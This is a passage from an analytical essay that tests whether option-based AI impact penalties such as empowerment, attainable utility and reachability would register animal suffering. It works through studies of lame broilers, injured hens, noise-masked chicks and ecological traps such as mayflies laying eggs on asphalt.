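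Inflammation temporarily reduces activity. Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues (2017), in *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors*, injected an irritant into both hind paws of mice. The mice ran less on a wheel the next day but were running normally by day 7, although their paws were still abnormally sensitive on day 9. When the team inflamed only one paw, it found no effect on running in two-hour sessions. But *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions* tracked running over ten days and found that mice with one inflamed paw ran less for two to three days. Some reports of normal behavior may therefore be due to observation periods that were too short.

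### Does more pain mean less ability?

If animals lost ability in proportion to their pain, a penalty on lost ability would at least rank painful injuries correctly. One way to check is to give the animals a painkiller and measure how much of the lost ability returns. The table shows what share of the gap in ability between lame and sound broilers the drug closed.

| Test | Sound | Lame | Lame, with painkiller | Share of gap closed |
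|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish obstacle course | 11 s | 34 s | 18 s | 70% |
| Time standing in water | 844 s | 141 s | 327 s | 26% |
| Steps onto barrier in 5 hours | 14.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 7% (not significant) |

These shares are only a rough guide to how much of the disability is due to pain, because the drug may not have relieved all the pain and may also have reduced swelling. But the shares vary so widely that an animal's loss of ability is a poor measure of its pain. For example, a bird with a painless deformity could be slower than a bird with a very sore joint.

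Mogil and colleagues found a clearer separation between paw sensitivity and gait with a second kind of nerve injury, which changed how mice put weight on the paw. Morphine, the nerve-pain drug gabapentin and a numbing cream each brought the paw's sensitivity back to normal, but none corrected the gait. Across 22 strains of mice, those with the most sensitive paws did not have the largest changes in gait. The correlation was −0.28, which was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what one would expect if pain caused both. Sheahan and colleagues also found that changes in running and gait were unrelated to paw sensitivity.

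The best comparison would be between how much ability an animal has lost and how strongly it seeks relief, because sensitivity to touch is not the same as pain. Only one experiment here, by Danbury and colleagues, compared the two across degrees of injury. Lamer broilers ate a larger share of drugged feed, which suggests that ability falls as pain rises, at least for leg problems in broilers, but a later team could not repeat the finding. The hens with healed fractures were slower than sound hens and also sought relief, but this does not show that the slowest hens sought it most.

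### Changed choices and lost abilities

Pain can change what an animal chooses to do without changing what it is able to do. Lame broilers visit the feeder less often, hens with fractures hesitate on the perch, and mice with inflamed paws run less for a few days. A careful measure of behavior could detect these changes, but option-based penalties measure only what the animal is able to do.

Hens' use of perches illustrates the difference between being unable to do something and avoiding it because it hurts. Hens with broken keels come down from perches less often than uninjured hens. Yet in *Early Onset of Laying and Bumblefoot Favor Keel Bone Fractures*, almost all hens perched at night regardless of keel condition, perhaps because natural selection strongly favored birds that slept out of reach of predators. Evidently the injured hens could still get up to a perch when it mattered enough.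 If they could also fly down but avoided it because it hurt, the pain would not have reduced their measured options.

A designer could respond by measuring the options an animal actually uses. Suppose a healthy hen divides her time equally among the feeder, the drinker, the perch and the nest box. If we take these shares as the probabilities of her actions, the mutual information between her actions and her location is 2 bits. If pain leads her to spend 70% of her time on the perch and 10% in each of the other places, it falls to about 1.36 bits, although her empowerment is still 2 bits. This measure would therefore reflect her pain, but it would also be 1.36 bits for a contented hen who divides her time the same way because she likes the perch. A healthy broiler that rests for most of the day would also count as badly off.

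It is sometimes unclear whether an animal is unwilling or unable to do something. A lame broiler that sits down in water after two minutes may be unable to stand any longer, or it may find standing too painful. An engineer who modeled the strength of the bird's bones and muscles might conclude that it could stand for 14 minutes. One who trained a model on videos of lame birds would probably conclude that it could not, and a penalty based on that model would count some of the pain as lost ability. Whether the penalty applied would depend on how the engineer built the model, even though the bird felt the same either way.

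Treating pain can also reduce ability. In the experiment by Nasr, Nicol and Murrell, morphine made all the hens drowsy, and they took 32 seconds instead of 12 to come down from the 100-centimeter perch. If morphine relieves pain in hens as it does in mammals, a farm system penalized for reducing hens' abilities would have a reason to withhold morphine from a hen in severe pain.

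## How much animal suffering would the penalties catch anyway?

Suffering often reduces an animal's options indirectly, such as by killing the animal or dulling its senses. An option-based penalty can catch some of this, but how much depends mainly on how far into the future the calculation extends and what the state description includes, and less on how badly the animal suffers. To give the penalties their best chance, suppose the designer bases them on the hen's abilities rather than the AI system's.

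### Death and illness

Death is the easiest harm to catch, because a dead animal controls nothing. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) demonstrated this in a small simulated world of blocks, some of them lava. An agent next to lava died, and its later moves had no effect. It could then reach only one location, so its empowerment was log₂ 1 = 0. The agent received no penalty for dying, but it avoided the lava because at each turn it chose the action that left the most locations within reach over the next 15 steps.

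Illness registers earlier than death if the calculation includes the risk of dying. Suppose a hen has 2 bits of empowerment on every day she is alive. If p is her chance of surviving each day and γ is the daily discount factor, the discounted sum that Yang and colleagues use comes to

2 + 2γp + 2(γp)² + … = 2/(1 − γp)

An infection that lowers an animal's daily survival probability from 0.999 to 0.995 cuts her expected remaining life from 1,000 days to 200. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted sum falls from about 182 to 134, or about 26%. Other discount factors give very different results.

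| Daily discount factor | Days until a bit counts for half | Cut in total empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 26% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 67% |
| 1 (no discount) | Never | 80% |

The discount factor applies to each step, so the length of a step matters too. The default in Turner and colleagues' AUP gridworlds was 0.996, which would make an agent reasonably far-sighted if a step were a day. If a step were a second, an effect about three minutes away would count half as much as one now, and a death an hour away would count less than a millionth as much.

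The same problem appeared in another experiment, where lava spread from the far corner and could eventually cover everything. Salge and colleagues report that the lava at first cut off only a few locations, so it barely affected what the agent did. The agent's estimated empowerment began to fall only around the tenth turn. A farm system with a similarly short horizon might not respond to an infection at the far end of the hen house until it had reached much of the flock.

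A study of wild baboons shows more realistically what a short horizon would miss. In *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons*, Campos, Archie and colleagues (2021) analyzed 14,173 hormone measurements from 242 adult females. Those with high glucocorticoids, whether current or accumulated over life, had a higher risk of death. In *STRESS AND DEATH*, Campos (2023) estimates that a female with persistently high levels would live 5.4 years less than one with persistently low levels. If the female with low levels could expect 15 more years and each faces a constant risk of death, the total empowerment of the female with high levels is 36% lower without a discount, 8% lower at a daily discount factor of 0.999 and 1% lower at 0.99. The study was observational, so disease may have raised both hormone levels and the risk of death, but the horizon has the same effect either way.

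Some evidence suggests that stress usually affects an animal's health. *Meta-analysis reveals between-population differences affect the link between glucocorticoids and population health* (Newediuk and Bath, 2023) combined 48 studies of animals exposed to stressors related to food shortage or predators. On average, the stressors raised glucocorticoids by 0.58 standard deviations and lowered measures such as survival, body condition and breeding success by 0.78. A penalty with a long horizon would probably catch part of this decline. But the two effects were not correlated overall, so a strong hormonal response did not reliably come with a large decline in health.

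Death also gets the same penalty whether it is quick or agonizing, apart from any penalty for abilities the animal loses before it dies. In the AUP experiments, ending the episode reduced every auxiliary goal's attainable utility to zero, so the agent lost exactly λ, the weight on the penalty, from its reward. If the utilities were a hen's, killing her would have the same effect. At the default weight of 0.67, a system that received a reward of 1 for killing her would keep 0.33, so it would go ahead.

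### Masked signals

Noise can reduce empowerment by making the results of an animal's actions less reliable. Suppose a chick can beg or stay silent, and its mother brings food only when it begs. In quiet conditions she always responds correctly, so the chick has 1 bit of control over whether she feeds it. If noise makes her respond wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the chick begs, its empowerment is

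1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

An error rate of one in ten therefore removes almost half the chick's control. If the mother misses one call in ten but never comes without one, the chick keeps 0.76 bits of control. Yang and colleagues point out that reachability measures can overlook this kind of loss, because a state may count as reachable even when only someone else's actions can bring it about. If a mother fed her chicks on a fixed schedule, the fed state would remain reachable, but begging would no longer make a difference.

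Noise can also hide information that an animal needs before it acts. Suppose a bird can flee left or right and a hawk is waiting on one side. If an alarm call tells the bird which side, it can choose between safety and capture, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it hears nothing, it can't control whether it gets caught, so it has 0 bits. If it misunderstands the call 10% of the time, it has about 0.53 bits. This fits the general result, described in Salge and colleagues' introduction to empowerment, that knowing more about the current situation can raise an agent's empowerment but never lower it.

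Masking a sound does not always reduce empowerment. In one of their examples, an agent gained no empowerment from sensing a box it could not push. By the same logic, drowning out a sound that comforts a hen would not reduce her empowerment if she could neither influence the sound nor use it to decide what to do.

An animal can also make up for masking by working harder, to its own detriment. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which constant white noise made tree swallow chicks beg more. Suppose each signal has an independent 10% chance of being misread. If a chick signals three times and its mother goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to 2.8%, and the chick recovers to 0.82 bits. The measured loss falls from 0.47 bits to 0.18, even though the chick has to signal three times as much.

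An engineer would need error rates to apply any of this to real birds. *Divergent effects of short-term and continuous anthropogenic noise exposure*, a study of western bluebirds, suggests one way to get them. If chicks fail to hear their parents arrive, more feeding attempts should fail in noise, and researchers can count those failures. Reaction times are harder to use. In *Noisy anthropogenic infrastructure interferes with alarm responses in Savannah sparrows (Passerculus sandwichensis)*, parents took longer to approach the nest after a recording of meadowlark song when background noise was louder. The trend was borderline (P = 0.055), and a delay alone doesn't show how often a bird misheard.

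### Weakness, avoidance and slow learning

The penalties catch weakness best when they count the options an animal has over a short horizon. Suppose a hen stands in the middle of a pen with 21 places in a row. A healthy hen moves one place per step, and a lame one needs three steps per place, which is roughly the difference between sound and lame broilers on the obstacle course. Over ten steps, the healthy hen can reach all 21 places (4.39 bits) and the lame one only seven (2.81 bits). Over 30 steps, both can reach all 21, so the difference disappears. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case, a maze where the agent has enough time to get from any square to any other, so all squares score the same.

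This need not conflict with the long horizon needed to catch a slow disease, although *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. A designer can set the two time scales separately, because the discounted sum from Yang and her co-authors has one setting for how many steps the animal gets to act and another for how much weight later moments get. Ten-step empowerment, added up over years with a discount factor near 1, would register both lameness and early death.

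It is hard to compute. When Turner and colleagues raised their discount factor from 0.996 toward 1, performance fell because the system needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. A hen's life would contain far more steps than an episode in their gridworlds.

The penalty detects poor learning only if the designer measures what an animal actually achieves instead of the best it could achieve. Suppose a rested magpie needs five attempts to learn which lid hides the food and a tired one needs ten, after which each finds a mealworm every time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per attempt, the tired bird's total is about 5% lower. At 0.5, it is 97% lower. A short horizon therefore greatly exaggerates the harm of a brief delay, even though it made a deadly infection look trivial. Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect at low discount factors, where their system incurred a heavy penalty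 just for moving because the auxiliary values depended so much on its immediate surroundings.

Standard empowerment does not measure avoidance, because the distribution of actions in the formula is only a device for scoring a state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains. A designer could stop counting the places a hen avoids, but the resulting loss would depend on how many other places remained, not on how unpleasant the avoided ones were. Removing one place of four lowers empowerment by log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, while removing one of 100 lowers it by 0.01 bits.

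### Adding the body to the state description

A penalty based on empowerment can miss an animal's pain even if it takes her physiology into account. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count, so a designer could include a hen's heart rate, hormones or some estimate of her pain. Constant pain would still leave her empowerment unchanged, because it would be present in every outcome and wouldn't change how many she can reach. An injury that hurts only when she walks fast would even raise her empowerment from 2 bits to 3, because she could reach each of her four places with or without pain, which makes eight distinguishable outcomes.

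Attainable utility does respond to inescapable pain. Suppose a hen makes one choice among four outcomes, and an auxiliary reward function gives each outcome an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Her attainable utility M is the highest of the four. Pain then turns the outcomes into four different states, each with its own random reward, and the highest of these is M′. The chance that all four rewards are below x is x⁴, so the expected absolute change is

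E|M − M′| = 2 ∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x⁴) dx = 2(1/5 − 1/9) = 8/45 ≈ 0.18

The penalty is no longer zero, but the calculation is the same if the four painful states come first and the painless ones second. Average attainable utility is 4/5 in both conditions, and the change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so a vet who cures the hen causes the same expected penalty as whoever injured her.

A decrease-only penalty doesn't solve this. It halves the expected change to 4/45, or about 0.09, both when pain begins and when it ends. Adding more random reward functions makes the average steadier but doesn't help the penalty distinguish causing pain from relieving it. The absolute penalty comes to about 0.15 after it is divided by the average attainable utility of 4/5 and multiplied by λ = 0.67. A farm system that would earn a reward of less than 0.15 for giving a hen a painkiller would therefore leave her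 in pain.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how severe the pain is. An itch and a crushing injury both replace four states with four others, so both produce 8/45. This is easier to fix, because the designer can let rewards change gradually with the amount of pain. If a reward function includes the term c × pain, with c drawn at random between −1 and 1, the size of the change in that term is on average half the change in pain, so worse pain tends to produce a larger penalty. The penalty would still treat relief and injury alike. To separate them, the designer would have to make c negative and penalize only decreases, which amounts to deciding that pain is bad for the hen.

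The same pain also counts for less when the animal has more options. With k outcomes, the expected change is

2k / ((k + 1)(2k + 1))

This is 0.33 for a hen confined to one place, 0.18 for four places and only 0.01 for 100. The best of 100 random rewards is nearly always close to 1, so replacing them all makes little difference. But the pain of a broken keel presumably differs far less than thirtyfold between a caged hen and a free-ranging one.

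### Do the worst harms get the largest penalties?

A penalty could miss some suffering and still be useful if it ranked harms roughly correctly. Simple cases from the hen house show how it can get the ranking wrong. The hen starts with four places within reach in every row, and in the third row she also has 12 places in the yard.

| What happens to the hen | How bad it probably is for her | Empowerment lost |
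|---|---|---|
| Severe constant pain, normal movement | Very bad | 0 bits |
| One place closed that she rarely uses | Slightly bad | 0.42 bits |
| Yard closed while she sleeps | Hardly bad at all | 2 bits |
| Painless death in her sleep | No suffering, but she loses her life | 2 bits |

Evidence from real animals is mixed. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes mink that spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths, but worked much harder for access to the bath. Their cortisol rose only when they were denied the bath. Counting places would give both losses the same penalty. Weighting places by time spent there would be worse, because it would rank the nest box first.

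The same review describes an experiment in which some monkeys could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise, others heard the noise but couldn't control it, and others never heard it. Only the monkeys that heard the noise without being able to control it had elevated cortisol. If the state includes sound, the lever gives a monkey 1 bit of control, the choice between noise and quiet, so a penalty would apply to removing the lever. But the monkeys that never heard the noise also had 0 bits of control over it, so exposing them to inescapable noise would incur no penalty.

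Losing control can itself be a harm, and here option-based measures have an advantage over watching what animals do. Polar bears showed less repetitive behavior and more social play when they had access to private dens, although they used the dens only 2% more of the time than when the dens were closed. Empowerment would count the open dens no matter how rarely the bears used them. *Updating the Five Provisions* also holds that perceived control affects how an animal feels even if the animal never uses it. Englund and Cronin list how much each additional option helps as an open question.

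### Trading pain for space

Because empowerment is a single total, gains for some animals can offset losses for others. Suppose each hen in a flock of 100 has four places to go, or 2 bits of empowerment. Ten develop such painful feet that they cannot move, which lowers the total by 20 bits. If the system then gives each of the other 90 hens a fifth place to go, the total rises by 90 × log₂(5/4), or about 29 bits. The net change is a gain of 9 bits, so a penalty only on decreases in the total would be zero.

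A designer can prevent this by penalizing each hen's losses separately, but gains can still offset losses within one bird. Suppose a disease halves the number of places a hen can reach while a new yard doubles the number available. She still has 2 bits but may be much worse off. Relative reachability does better here because it counts the loss of each state separately, so a new place cannot cancel the loss of an old one.

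Including pain in the state description doesn't stop the trade under AUP. When inescapable pain replaced four outcomes with four others, the expected decrease in attainable utility was 4/45, or about 0.089. If the system also doubles the hen's space, she has eight painful outcomes, and the expected decrease is

∫₀¹ x⁸(1 − x⁴) dx = 1/9 − 1/13 = 4/117 ≈ 0.034

The extra space reduces a decrease-only penalty for the pain by 62%. On average, her attainable utility even rises, from 4/5 to 8/9.

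Space may be good for hens, and some trade-off may be reasonable, but the exchange rate here comes from counting outcomes and isn't based on what the space is worth to a hen in pain. Animals also don't always make full use of extra room. *Effects of personality and rearing-history on the welfare of captive Asiatic lions*, a study of 35 lions, found that lions in larger enclosures tended to use the space slightly less evenly (r = 0.36).

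### What a proper test would involve

No published study appears to have measured how well losses of empowerment or attainable utility track losses of welfare in real animals. The closest work is on behavioral diversity. Zoo researchers calculate it with the same entropy formula that underlies empowerment, but they apply the formula to what animals do rather than what they could do. The difference matters because, as *Investigating Unused Tools for the Animal Behavioral Diversity Toolkit* notes, an animal in chronic pain or stress may stay inactive even when it has opportunities.

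*Behavioral diversity as a potential positive indicator of animal welfare* by Miller, Lauderdale and colleagues (2021) is the largest study of this kind, covering 47 bottlenose dolphins at 25 facilities. Observers counted 12 kinds of behavior, such as jumping and playing with objects. Dolphins with more varied behavior had less cortisol in their feces and spent less time repeatedly swimming a fixed route, which is a sign of poor welfare. An extra 100 nanograms of cortisol per gram of feces went with a diversity score about 0.2 lower, and scores ranged from 0.11 to 1.45. Miller and colleagues consider this slope low. They also left abnormal and lethargic behavior out of the index, so the index already included a judgment about what is good for dolphins.

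Other species mostly show the same pattern. In *Behavioral Diversity as a Potential Indicator of Positive Animal Welfare*, Miller, Vicino and colleagues (2020) found that behavioral diversity increased in 22 of 28 studies of enriched or improved enclosures. Results for cheetahs conflicted. More diverse behavior went with lower stress hormones in one study and higher ones in another, perhaps because the second counted resting as a behavior. If including one behavior can reverse a correlation, an engineer's choice of which possible actions to list could matter just as much. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated behavioral diversity as a measure of welfare.

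A direct test would have to measure options and welfare in the same animals while varying pain and restriction separately. Researchers could take hens with and without broken keels, give half of each group a painkiller, and close off different numbers of places in their pens. They would estimate each hen's options by offering rewards large enough to show what she can reach when she is strongly motivated. They would estimate her welfare by measuring how hard she works for pain relief or for access to a closed place. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the usual 80% probability would take about 85 hens.

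The researchers should report the correlation for each kind of harm as well as overall. Loss of options might correlate closely with welfare among hens kept in smaller pens but not at all among hens with sore feet, and the overall correlation would then depend mostly on how many of each the study included. Even a strong correlation on today's farms could weaken once an AI system is trying to keep the penalty low, because the system would tend to choose harms that leave options intact, like the loud compressor, over harms that remove them, like closing half the hen house.

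## When do extra options make animals worse off?

An AI system can also harm an animal by giving it more options, for example by putting up a nest box that attracts birds but overheats in summer. Option-based penalties are bad at detecting this kind of harm because they measure how well an animal could do if it always chose its best option, and an extra option can't lower that.

### Why a perfect chooser can't lose

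Suppose an animal can take any action in a set K, and someone adds a new action b. Each old action still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Every way of distributing its choices that the animal could use before is still possible, because it can give b a probability of zero, and the mutual information is then the same as before. Empowerment is the maximum over all these distributions, so it can't be smaller:

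max over choices from K ∪ {b} of I(A; S′) ≥ max over choices from K of I(A; S′)

The same reasoning applies to optimal value. The best plan the animal had before is still available, so its best expected reward can't fall. For a single choice among outcomes worth v₁ to vₖ, this is just

max(v₁, …, vₖ, v_new) ≥ max(v₁, …, vₖ)

Reachability can't fall either, because the reachability of a state is the optimal value for the goal of getting there.

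The proof applies only if the old actions keep their outcomes. If a garden feeder attracts hawks, the hedge beside it becomes more dangerous too, and a bird can end up worse off even if it never visits the feeder. The proof also doesn't cover animals that make mistakes, which may do worse with the new option even though their best possible result is the same.

### A bird with two nest sites

Suppose a bird has one nest site, where it would raise 5 young. An AI system that manages the land adds a second site that looks better to the bird, though it would raise only 1 there. The bird's empowerment rises from log₂ 1 = 0 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and it can still raise 5 young by choosing the original site. But if it picks the new site 80% of the time, it will raise an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 young, 64% fewer than before.

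The table compares this with adding a helpful site, which the bird also picks 80% of the time and where it would raise 7 young.

| New site | Average young raised | Change in empowerment | Change in best attainable number of young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields 1 | Falls from 5 to 1.8 | +1 bit | 0 |
| Yields 7 | Rises from 5 to 6.6 | +1 bit | +2 |

A decrease-only penalty is zero in both rows, whichever measure it uses. An absolute penalty on empowerment is 1 bit in both rows, so it discourages the helpful site as much as the harmful one. An absolute penalty on the best attainable number of young is worse, since it is zero for the harmful site and 2 for the helpful one. Random auxiliary goals don't help either, because if each site gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best site rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in both cases.

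Penalizing only decreases in empowerment can discourage a system from removing the harmful site. If somebody else built the site and the system removes it, the bird's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. The system is then penalized, even though the bird's average number of young rises from 1.8 to 5.

The worse site can reduce the number of young the bird raises even if the bird doesn't prefer it. If the bird picks that site with probability q, it raises an average of 5 − 4q young. A bird that can't tell the sites apart averages 3, and one that picks the worse site a tenth of the time averages 4.6.

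### How a reliable cue becomes misleading

A migrating bird that chooses a territory in May can't know how many caterpillars there will be in June, so it relies on cues, such as fresh green leaves, that predicted good breeding in the past. If people change the landscape quickly, those cues may no longer predict breeding success. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, call a habitat an ecological trap if animals settle there at least as readily as in other available habitats but do worse there. An evolutionary trap is the broader term for any case in which a once reliable cue leads an animal to make a harmful choice, including a choice of food, mate or migration time.

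Traps can arise in three ways. A poor place may become more attractive, as when asphalt reflects light much as water does. A good place may become worse without looking any different. Both changes may also happen at once. For example, when foresters cut clearings with long, winding edges, the edges attract both indigo buntings and the predators that raid their nests.

Only some of these changes add an option. Suppose the bird starts with two sites that yield 5 and 3 young, and picks the better one 80% of the time, for an average of 4.6. If the better site deteriorates until it yields 1 but looks the same as before, the average falls to 1.4, a loss of 3.2. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, but the best attainable number of young falls from 5 to 3, so a penalty on attainable utility would count a loss of only 2. When the trap is a new site, the penalty counts no loss at all.

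Other animals can also provide the misleading cue. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that animals also make the opposite mistake, underusing good habitat and avoiding safe places that look dangerous. So an engineer who adds a good nest site can't assume that any bird will benefit from it.

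### Telling a trap from poor habitat

Many animals live in poor habitat because stronger rivals have taken the good places. Ecologists call a habitat a sink if deaths there outnumber births, so that its population depends on newcomers from elsewhere. A sink is a trap only if animals choose it when better habitat is available to them. The distinction matters for conservation because, according to *When good animals love bad habitats*, population models that treat traps as ordinary sinks can overestimate a population's chance of survival.

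Robertson and Hutto require three pieces of evidence for a trap. The animals must prefer the habitat or like it as much as another one, survival or breeding success must differ between the two, and it must be lower in the habitat they chose. Only five of the 45 papers that scientists had presented or cited as evidence of traps met this standard, and two of those five had no replicated study plots.

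Most of the papers did not measure preference adequately. Only eight used a reasonable method, while 18 relied on the density of animals or nests, which can be high because dominant animals have driven the others there. Choice experiments and the order in which migrants occupy territories provide better evidence. The low pass rate doesn't show that traps are rare, since many of the studies had other aims and preference is hard to measure in the wild.

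Egg-laying midges show why both preference and outcome matter. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, offered female midges dishes of water from four urban wetlands. The females preferred water from the wetlands with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived just as well in it, so there was no sign of a trap. When offered water of varying saltiness, the females partly avoided the saltiest but still laid some eggs there, and fewer of those hatched. An option that animals avoid is not strictly a trap, but by the same arithmetic as for nest sites, it can do harm even if they choose it only occasionally.

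Animals also often choose well. *Northern Bobwhite roost site selection influences survival during the non-breeding season* tested whether these quail were choosing dangerous places to sleep and found no support for such a trap. Birds with the strongest preference for woody cover had an estimated 60% chance of surviving the 181-day season, compared with averages of 31% and 40% in the two years of the study.

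### Insects that mistake roads for water

Many aquatic insects find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, which is light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural water typically polarizes 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces such as asphalt and dark car paint often polarize 80% to 99%. To an insect that prefers stronger polarization, a road can therefore look more like water than a pond does.

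*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes mayflies swarming, mating and laying eggs on such roads. Its field experiments are among the few that Robertson and Hutto accept as strong evidence of a trap. None of the eggs can hatch, so in terms of the nest-site example, the new option yields 0. Lamps may extend the problem into the night, since asphalt also polarizes lamplight (*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*).

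Insects are not all equally vulnerable to artificial surfaces that polarize light. Sandoval-Granillo and her co-authors set out four trays beside natural water at 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays reflected strongly polarized light and two reflected weakly polarized light, and one tray in each pair contained water. Most of the local dragonfly and damselfly species were not attracted to the trays. Responses differed little between a nature reserve and a town, which gives little support to the idea that insects near towns have evolved to avoid such traps. However, the team saw 130 males and only six females, and analyzed only the males, so the experiment provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

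The harm can be reduced without removing any options. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* found that solar panels with a cover that copies the texture of rose petals attracted almost no horseflies or mayflies in field experiments. An insect can land on the textured panel as easily as on a smooth one, so its options are the same. Penalizing an AI system only for changing the insects' options would therefore give it no reason to choose the textured cover.

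### Birds that settle in the wrong place

Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues (2011), in *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, studied red-backed shrikes in southern Belgium. The birds traditionally breed on farmland, but foresters have given them a new option by clearing large blocks of spruce plantation. Over three springs, males arrived in the clearings on average more than three days earlier than on farmland, and males with longer wings, a sign of age and probably dominance, settled there more often. Yet pairs on farmland nested more successfully, had about half a nestling more per brood, and had young in better condition.

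The researchers did not measure whether adults survived better in the clearings, which could have made up for the smaller broods. They also measured breeding success, not how the birds felt. A shrike with a slightly smaller brood may be just as content, but a nestling in poor condition may well be hungry.

The harm to chicks is clearer among red-necked grebes, water birds that nest on carp ponds in eastern Poland. When the grebes arrive in spring, ponds stocked with year-old carp contain some fish small enough for the adults to eat. By the time the chicks hatch, those fish are too big for the chicks to eat and have eaten many of the insects and tadpoles the chicks need. Other ponds start the season with tiny fry, which offer little food at first but plenty later. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed marked birds to see whether they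 learned from a bad year.

The grebes did respond sensibly. Birds from bad ponds moved the next year in 33 of 40 cases, and birds from good ponds in only 12 of 53. Of the 33 moves from bad ponds, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before. But fish farmers change the stock from year to year, so a pond that was good one summer may be bad the next. Many of the grebes that had moved were therefore trapped again, as were some that had stayed on a previously good pond. Learning helps an animal only if the options stay roughly as good or bad as they were when it learned about them.

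### A trap that emerged in the laboratory

An option can also become a trap because the animals change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, let spider mites, tiny plant-eating pests, choose between tomato and cucumber leaves. Four populations had to choose tomato, four had to choose cucumber, and four had to alternate between the two each generation. In each test, the researchers placed 100 females from each population where the two leaves met, waited 24 hours, and bred the next generation only from the mites on the required plant. All the mites lived on tomato between tests.

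After ten generations, none of the populations had clearly changed its preference. The mites still tended to choose cucumber, even where the researchers had selected for tomato in every generation. But they now bred better on tomato than on cucumber, though at the start they had bred about equally well on both. Mites raised on tomato chose it more often than mites raised on cucumber did, so experience improved their choices but did not fully correct them.

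The experiment is valuable because Mortier and Bonte measured preference and breeding success before and after the trap appeared. The cause of the trap is less certain. Breeding success on cucumber fell, possibly through random genetic drift in small populations, while living on tomato kept the mites adapted to it. The mites had the same two leaves to choose from throughout, so counting their options would have shown no change.

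### What traps do to whole populations

Adding a trap and spoiling a good habitat can have quite different effects on a population. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) compares the two in a computer model of migratory birds. The landscape had room for about 1,000 birds. Populations grew by about 7% a year in the good habitat and 2% in the moderate one, and the birds preferred the good one. After 20 simulated years, the researchers either spoiled some of the good habitat or turned unused land into attractive new habitat that was as poor as the spoiled habitat, then ran the model for another 100 years.

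Populations were more likely to die out when existing habitat deteriorated into a trap than when a trap was added, because an added trap left the good habitat intact and some birds continued to use it. The comparison somewhat overstates this difference, since spoiling the best habitat also makes the landscape worse overall. When Fletcher and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Both kinds of trap reduced the number of birds. Some populations escaped by evolving a preference for the better habitat, which required enough variation between parents and offspring.

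Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modeled metapopulations (local populations linked by animals that move between them). They created traps by lowering survival or breeding in some patches and making those patches more attractive. They generated 3,000 combinations of landscape, species and trap, kept the 2,688 in which the population would not have shrunk without traps, and ran each landscape with and without traps. The traps almost always did harm, and the median fall in the growth rate was 45%.

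That figure is not an estimate for wild populations, because the researchers drew the model's settings from very wide ranges. For example, traps made up anywhere from 10% to 100% of the patches. The model is more useful for showing what makes traps worse. Traps did the most damage when they were common, attractive and greatly reduced survival or fertility. Lower survival slowed population growth more than lower fertility did.

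In rare cases, traps helped the population, mainly when an attractive but only slightly harmful patch lay in the middle of the network and served as a stepping stone between better patches. Positive effects were 19 times as likely when the researchers modeled mobile animals in a good landscape with few, highly attractive and nearly harmless traps. A designer who penalized every trap equally would therefore sometimes discourage a change that helps the population, but these cases were too rare to suggest that traps are generally harmless.

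### Poisons that look like food

Food can be an evolutionary trap too. Some Australian predators eat cane toads, a poisonous species that people introduced. Sea turtles swallow plastic, some of which resembles their prey. Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2018, from records of dead turtles, that a turtle with 14 pieces of plastic in its gut has a 50% chance of dying from them. The plastic doesn't reduce the turtles' food supply, so having the option to eat it wouldn't harm a turtle that could always recognize it.

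Lead ammunition, by contrast, contaminates food that scavengers already eat. California condors swallow bullet fragments in carcasses and gut piles that hunters leave behind. Finkelstein and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 20% of free-flying condors each year had enough lead in their blood to need treatment. As long as some carcasses are clean, a condor's attainable utility would hardly fall, because a perfect chooser with full information would avoid the lead and could still find an equally good meal.

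People design poisoned bait to exploit animals' mistakes. Rats are wary of new foods and quickly learn to avoid anything that makes them ill, so common rat poisons, which prevent blood from clotting, take several days to kill. By the time a rat feels sick, it has often eaten a lethal dose. Suppose a rat on the egg farm has four places to feed, which is 2 bits of empowerment. When the system puts out bait at a fifth, the rat's empowerment rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

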